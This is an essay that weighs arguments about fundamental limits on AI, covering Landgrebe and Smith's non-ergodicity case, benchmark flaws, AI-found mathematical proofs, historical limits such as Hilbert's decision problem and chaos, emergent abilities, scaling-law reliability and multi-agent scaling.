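*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines chaos with Gödel's theorem about what formal systems can't prove. It claims no new result about either, but argues that an AI can't compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate in every possible chaotic environment.

Some version of this claim is probably true, since an environment could imitate an arbitrary program, as in Moore's systems. But the paper only sketches a proof. A full proof would show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose prediction horizon reveals whether the program stops, whereas Ganguly just states that the problem "relates to the halting problem". The step from Gödel is weaker still, because a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove an error bound for a particular simulation.

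The proposition also has little practical effect. An AI doesn't need a method that works in every conceivable environment. The paper gives the standard formula for the horizon, which forecasters can use once they estimate how fast a system's errors grow. Ganguly suggests that mistakes in long chains of reasoning may reflect the same limit, but calls this interpretation illustrative rather than empirical. Meyerson's team avoided such mistakes over more than a million moves by having the model vote on each one.

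### A gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a million times gets about the same average as a million people who each roll it once.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so wealth averaged over all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

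After two rounds, four players who each started with €100 and had the four possible sequences of luck would have €225, €90, €90 and €36. Their average is €110.25, although three of them have lost money. The gap widens quickly:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €100 |
| 2 | €110 | €90 |
| 10 | €163 | €59 |
| 100 | €13,150 | €0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average.

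### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. They use "complex system" to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They hold that such systems behave non-ergodically and that mathematics can describe them only partly and for limited purposes. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no amount of computing power will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately.

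They think machine learning can't overcome this. Low error in training reliably predicts low error in use only if the training data and the situations in use come from the same probability distribution. Human behaviour and the world around it keep changing, so no sample of the past represents what an AI will meet later.

They say that nobody can obtain the brain's equations and starting state. They don't claim that the brain would be uncomputable if these were known, and their position involves no soul or other non-physical ingredient. An exact simulation would require the quantum state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its environment. They are also right that the theorems on what large neural networks can represent don't show that training will find a suitable network.

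Non-ergodicity alone, however, doesn't make a process impossible to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone who knows its two multipliers can calculate the average gain, the typical loss and a player's chance of being ahead. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They then need a reason beyond the mathematics of ergodicity why real systems can't be modelled well enough.

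The argument is also too broad. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems whose behaviour mathematical models can't capture. The atmosphere is one of these, yet AI models usefully forecast its large-scale patterns up to about nine days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models among them, so how much a partial model can do is an empirical question.

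Their best point is about changing distributions, because trained systems often do fail in situations unlike their training data. Wolfram gives a small example of a neural network that learned one stretch of a wave but couldn't continue it. He adds that a network trained on whole families of mathematical functions would surely manage it, so broader training can make an otherwise new situation familiar. An AI can also take in new information while it works, as a language model does when it reads a document written after its training.

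A learner may still succeed without a guarantee, and some guarantees don't require a fixed distribution. The idealised predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on any stream produced by a 1,000-bit program, whether or not the stream is ergodic. It needs far too much computation to run, but it shows that learning from a changing world isn't mathematically impossible in general.

### Building an ability without modelling the brain

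Even if nobody can ever model the brain, someone might still build something equally capable. The Wright brothers built an airplane without a mathematical model of a bird. Chess programs beat grandmasters without imitating their brains, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without following the motion of its atoms. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires a further premise, that reproducing the whole human system is the only way to get its abilities.

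They support this premise by noting that intoxication and neurological disease impair thinking, which they take as evidence that intelligence requires the whole system to function. But damage to a system shows which parts that system relies on, and other designs may rely on different ones. An injured wing stops a bird from flying, for example, but aeroplanes don't need feathers.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. If the brain has this ability, then a physical object can have it, and evolution produced it without a model of the brain or of the world the brain would face. Similarly, engineers who train a neural network choose a design and a measure of success without fully specifying the behaviour they want. Their method may prove too weak, since evolution had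 billions of years and a different kind of material, but the lack of a model of the brain wouldn't be the reason.

Their reply to brain simulation has a similar gap. They say that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was copied couldn't predict it either, and counts as generally intelligent. If the copy could hold a conversation and learn a new job as well as that person, it would be an AGI.

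### The benchmark evidence

Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their 2026 paper to the evidence that AI systems are already becoming more general. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which draws on software that isn't public, leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

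The memorised solutions are a good reason to distrust high scores, but many of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith warn that part of the drop is due to SWE-bench Pro's longer and harder tasks. They also note that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output, and they accept that flawed benchmarks don't show that models lack the ability.

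They do make a testable prediction, that machines will fail on new problems kept out of the training data, because in their view a machine can't handle a sequence of tokens that wasn't in its training data. They say Apple's puzzle experiments already make this obvious, despite the flaws in those tests. Taken literally, the prediction was false when they wrote it. Nearly every paragraph a user types is a sequence that no training set contains, and models usually respond to it sensibly.

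A more charitable reading is that models can't solve new kinds of problems. Open questions in mathematics test this well, because no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave a ChatGPT model a 60-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The model proved it with a method no human had thought of, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Price used a single prompt and that the proof has passed a formal check in Lean.

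On 20 November, six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors, though his own readable account of the proof is still incomplete. Because Alpöge is an expert and worked on the problem with Claude, the Erdős proof is clearer evidence of what a model can do with little help.

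Training data could still contain useful hints about an open problem. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked the company whether its model had seen his private prompts on the same problem. Buckmaster told Scientific American that an OpenAI researcher said no but wouldn't say whether training had involved user data. Even if hints did leak into the training data, a model that turns them into a new proof is doing more than repeating that data.

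Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics is the most favourable subject for a machine because its rules are fixed, while their thesis is about open-ended situations such as conversation and a world that keeps changing. But in 2026, AI systems out-persuaded debate champions in conversation. In that summer's Metaculus contest, the team of bots almost matched the professional forecasters on questions whose answers could not have been in any training data, because the events had not yet happened.

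## Emergent behaviour and limits found only in hindsight

Landgrebe and Smith describe the limit they expect, but someone who expects a limit that nobody has described yet has to argue from history. Mathematicians around 1930, AI researchers in the late 1950s and meteorologists after the Second World War all hoped for very general methods. In each case, someone later found a reason why the method couldn't exist or would rarely work. The same may happen to people who are confident about AI today.

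### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises in formal logic. For example, if every clerk has a manager, it doesn't follow that one person manages every clerk. They considered this the main problem of mathematical logic, because mathematicians can write most of their subject as premises and conclusions. Two years later, Hilbert ended a speech in Königsberg with "We must know. We will know." The day before, Kurt Gödel had told a conference in the same city that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof from the usual axioms.

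Gödel's theorem left open whether a procedure could recognise which statements have proofs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that none could. Turing showed how to describe any program in logical formulas, with premises that describe how the program starts and which rules it follows, and a conclusion that it eventually stops. The conclusion follows from the premises exactly when the program stops, so a procedure for recognising provable statements would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Cook's proof that satisfiability is NP-complete uses much the same translation, with a limit on the program's running time.

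Some mathematicians had never shared Hilbert's confidence. G. H. Hardy said in a 1928 lecture that there was of course no such procedure, since it would end mathematicians' work.

### The combinatorial explosion

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Simon and Newell soon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. They expected their programs' method, searching through possible steps using rules of thumb, to work on much larger problems.

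The searches grew too fast. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the standard calculation for chess. With about 35 possible moves in each position and 80 moves in a game, counting both players, there are about 10¹²³ possible games. A program can skip moves that the opponent would refute, but at best this halves the exponent, leaving about 10⁶¹ games.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who had reviewed the field for a British research council, named this "combinatorial explosion" as the main reason for its disappointing results. The government then cut most of its support for AI research. By then, Cook and Karp had shown that many search problems are NP-complete, so the trouble probably wasn't specific to these programs. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that no theorem caused the loss of funding by itself. Slow hardware and exaggerated promises contributed too.

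Gödel anticipated the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, where he asked how quickly the work of finding a proof grows with the length of the proof. If the work grew only about as fast as the length or its square, he wrote, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions.

### Von Neumann's plans for the weather

In 1950 von Neumann's team used one of the first electronic computers to forecast the weather. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled von Neumann saying that meteorologists would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones with small pushes at the right place and time. In 1955 von Neumann wrote in *Fortune* magazine that people might deliberately change the climate within decades, for example by spreading dark material over ice to make it absorb more sunlight.

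Controlling a storm with a small push requires calculating the push's effects. Lorenz's work in the 1960s implied that this calculation fails beyond a couple of weeks, because disturbances too small to measure grow as fast as the push does. Henri Poincaré had described the same sensitivity in 1908, with the weather as one of his examples, but his description had little effect on meteorologists' plans.

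### Barriers that gave way

People have also believed in limits that turned out not to exist. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was probably one, and AI disproved another a few months earlier.

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which have 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A finer grid allows more pairs. If the unit is five grid steps, a point can have 12 neighbours one unit away instead of 4, because 3² + 4² = 5². Four are five steps along its row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that with carefully chosen grid spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement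 does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. It built grids in more and more dimensions from number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers, then projected them onto the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that people have checked. The exponent in that proof exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of pairs it guarantees reaches twice the number of points only when there are about 2 to the power 10³⁷ points. Nobody could have found such a counterexample by drawing dots. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, has since improved the construction. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831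 lines of Lean that assumes only two older theorems.

The conjecture had survived for 80 years, but mathematicians had spent most of that time trying to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told Scientific American that the experts who studied the AI's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. The tools to find one already existed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed something, but he guessed that such problems would turn out not to be rare.

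A second system soon came close to the same result. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The agents worked in 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The researchers started the run after the conjecture had been settled, so they knew the problem was worth the effort.

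Sometimes the supposed barrier is just a problem's reputation for difficulty. Since the 1970s, mathematicians had failed to prove that any network without a bridge (a line whose removal would cut the network in two) has a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof by combining known methods. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests that experts and students avoid problems known to be hard, which preserves those problems' reputation.

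AI research has had false barriers too. In the early 1990s, researchers explained why networks with many layers were so hard to train. The training program works backwards from the output, and the signal it uses to adjust each layer can shrink by a constant factor at every layer. With the units then in use, the factor could easily be 1/4, which shrinks the signal about a millionfold over ten layers. This mathematical result is still true, but its conditions no longer apply because engineers later changed the units, chose better starting weights and added connections that skip layers. By 2015 they were training networks of more than 150 layers.

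### How much the history supports

Anyone who argues from Hilbert, early AI and von Neumann has chosen cases that ended in a surprise. Nobody has a list of all the fields whose researchers were confident, including those that met no unforeseen limit, so we can't estimate how often confidence comes before such a limit. The word "unforeseen" is also too strong, since Hardy, Gödel and Poincaré each suspected a limit years before others accepted it.

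The three hopes were fragile because a single hard case can refute a claim about all cases. Hilbert wanted a procedure for every formula, the early AI researchers wanted one kind of search for every problem, and von Neumann wanted forecasts good enough to steer storms weeks ahead. By this analogy, we should doubt any claim that an AI will solve every problem. The analogy gives much less reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at most of the things people do.

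In all three cases, progress continued well past the level it had reached when the limit became known. Turing's paper introduced the theoretical model behind general-purpose computers. A program proved an open conjecture in algebra in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so both of Simon and Newell's milestones arrived about 30 years late. Weather forecasts have improved by roughly one day per decade. A 30-year delay would still matter a great deal to anyone planning for AI in the 2030s.

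Theorists also often identified limits before they became practical obstacles. Turing proved that some problems are uncomputable before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and Lorenz found that chaos limits weather prediction when useful forecasts reached only a few days ahead. The combinatorial explosion is the exception, because programmers ran into it before theorists explained it. Today's AI is more like that case, since engineers build systems whose abilities no theory predicts in detail.

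### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers is a typical example. GPT-3 models could hardly do it until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the design and the training data, and Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower it. Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to maths problems only once it had around 100 billion parameters.

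One of their examples looked like a barrier at first. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that this might be because the model was designed to read text only from left to right. Google's PaLM had the same basic design, but its version with 540 billion parameters beat chance.

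### The objection about metrics

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), they use the same arithmetic that may explain the sudden failures at the Tower of Hanoi. If a model's mistakes are independent and it gets each step right with probability p, it gets all L steps right with probability pᴸ. For a task of 50 steps:

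| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right | Average number of right steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 47.5 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 49.5 |

If only a perfect answer gets credit, a useless model seems to turn into a fairly good one, but counting the correct steps shows a gradual improvement from 45 to 49.5.

Small tests make the jump in ability look sharper. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting every answer wrong on a 100-question test, so it may appear to lack the ability entirely. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. Performance also improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers.

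Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the expected text, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the score also depended on how much probability the model gave each option.

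Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but they thought this explained only part of the effect. Later work supports them on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer on two large multiple-choice exams. This probability also began to rise only after the models were good enough at predicting text in general.

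*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A jump in performance between two model sizes may therefore occur because the larger model happened to fall in the better-performing cluster.

For users, the strict score is often the right one, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection matters more for prediction. If accuracy per step improves steadily, a developer can measure it in small models and estimate when larger ones will complete the whole task.

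### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training. A common form is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the floor that the loss approaches when both p and d grow without limit.

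Such curves often predict the loss of larger models well, but people want to know what a model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it jumped, got worse, rose and fell again, or showed no clear trend.

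The pattern for a given task could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily while another group's did not, although both groups used several of the same collections of training text. Lourie and colleagues add that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

A follow-up found that one such difficulty was a weakness of method. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws don't hold for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and checked the resulting law on a model with 268 million. They could see no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations for each size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small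 models are much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The floor, E, remained uncertain because estimates from separate sets of 128 training runs agreed near the data but gave very different floors. Larger experiments have had the same problem. The best-known scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has a floor of 1.69. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got 1.82.

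A made-up example shows why this is so hard. The error on curve A is 3x^(−0.1), where x is the scale, and it approaches zero as x grows. The error on curve B is 0.5 + 2.5x^(−0.125), so it never falls below 0.5.

| Scale, x | Error on curve A | Error on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| 1 million | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10 billion | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The curves differ by less than 1% across a hundredfold increase in scale, so ordinary noise would hide the difference. Someone with data from only that range couldn't tell whether there is a floor at 0.5. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the curve begins to flatten.

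### Whether boundaries can emerge

If an ability can appear at a certain scale, improvement might also stop at one. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula for curves that bend. The formula joins several simple scaling laws, each with its own rate of improvement, and has constants for where each bend occurs and how sharp it is. On a standard set of tests, it predicted performance at larger scales better than four earlier formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

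Caballero and colleagues note that a formula with enough bends can fit any smooth curve, so they judged it only on held-out data. But in most of these tests, the fitting data already included the region around a bend. The formula can describe a bend once it has begun but may not be able to predict one beforehand.

Suppose an error falls in proportion to x^(−0.1) up to some scale D and then stops falling. If the bend is fairly sharp, the formula multiplies the original curve by (1 + (x/D)⁵)^0.02. At a tenth of D, this raises the error by two parts in ten million, which no experiment would detect. The error is 1.4% above the original curve at D and 26% above it at ten times D. A gentler bend is easier to detect early. If the factor is (1 + x/D)^0.1, the error is already 1% above the curve at a tenth of D, which careful measurements might reveal.

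A limit could therefore appear as suddenly as an ability, and data from smaller models might give no sign of it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) likewise describes extrapolations from bending curves as inherently uncertain. However, the formula gives no reason to expect a bend at a particular scale, and a bend can also make a curve steeper.

A strict score can also make a model appear to have reached a limit when it is still getting better. On the 50-step task, improving the accuracy per step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 raises the share of perfect answers only from 99.5% to 99.95%. A graph of the scores would look flat, although the model makes a tenth as many mistakes and could handle tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

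### When more agents make results worse

Developers can also scale up AI by having several copies of a model work together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. All had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
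|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinating agent | +80.8% |
| Searching the web, with agents that talk directly to one another | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, with any kind of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a loss of 70% would turn a score of 50 into 15. Agents can analyse a company's revenue, costs and competitors separately and combine the results at the end, but in the planning game each step depends on the ones before. The agents in that game used part of their budget on messages, which left less for planning, and a short message can't contain everything its sender knows. By the study's measure, teams of independent agents also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator who checked the work.

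On average, adding agents began to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This limit emerges with scale, so a developer who tested teams with a weak model might see a benefit that disappears with a stronger one. The 45% figure is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in the results.

The boundary applies to a technique, not to what the models can achieve. Average performance rose with the underlying model's ability, both for single agents and for every kind of team. A coordinator could also avoid most of the loss by recognising a sequential task and giving it to one agent. This is often feasible, since Kim and colleagues predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations.

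### Telling a limit from other plateaus

If AI systems stop improving at a task, a limit on what any system can do is only one possible explanation, and the others are easier to test.

If the method is weak, a different one should do better with the same resources. A single success rules out a limit at that level, as when Lourie and colleagues found a scaling law just by trying more settings. Failures are much weaker evidence, and their weight depends on how hard people tried. The unit-distance conjecture stood for 80 years partly because few mathematicians looked for a counterexample. Wood suggests that people spend more time playing devil's advocate, which AI makes easier.

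A test may also have no room left to show progress. If 6% of the answers in its key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 94%, and several companies' models would level off near that score together. A harder test, or the same test with a corrected key, would show differences between the models again. If every model scores zero, giving credit for partial answers can reveal whether they are improving.

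A shortage of data looks different, because a larger model hardly helps while more data does. In the formula for the loss, a model trained on a fixed amount of text can't get below E + B/dᵇ, however large it is. By Besiroglu's estimates, this floor is 1.95 for 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and 1.87 for ten times as many. Someone who could only vary the size of the model would easily mistake the higher floor for a permanent one.

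The best evidence for a true limit is a proof that covers every possible method. Without a proof, the most convincing evidence would be that very different methods, and people too, all approach the same level of performance without passing it, even with far more data and computing power. The methods would have to be independent, because language models trained on the same texts might all stop at the same level due to shared gaps in what they learned.

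Engineers who design codes for noisy radio and telephone links have faced one real limit and another that turned out to be false. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every such link has a maximum rate at which messages can get through with almost no errors. For decades, practical codes fell well short of that rate, and many engineers came to regard a lower figure, the cutoff rate, as the practical maximum. In 1993 a new kind of code passed the cutoff rate. Several quite different kinds of code now come very close to Shannon's limit, and none has exceeded it.
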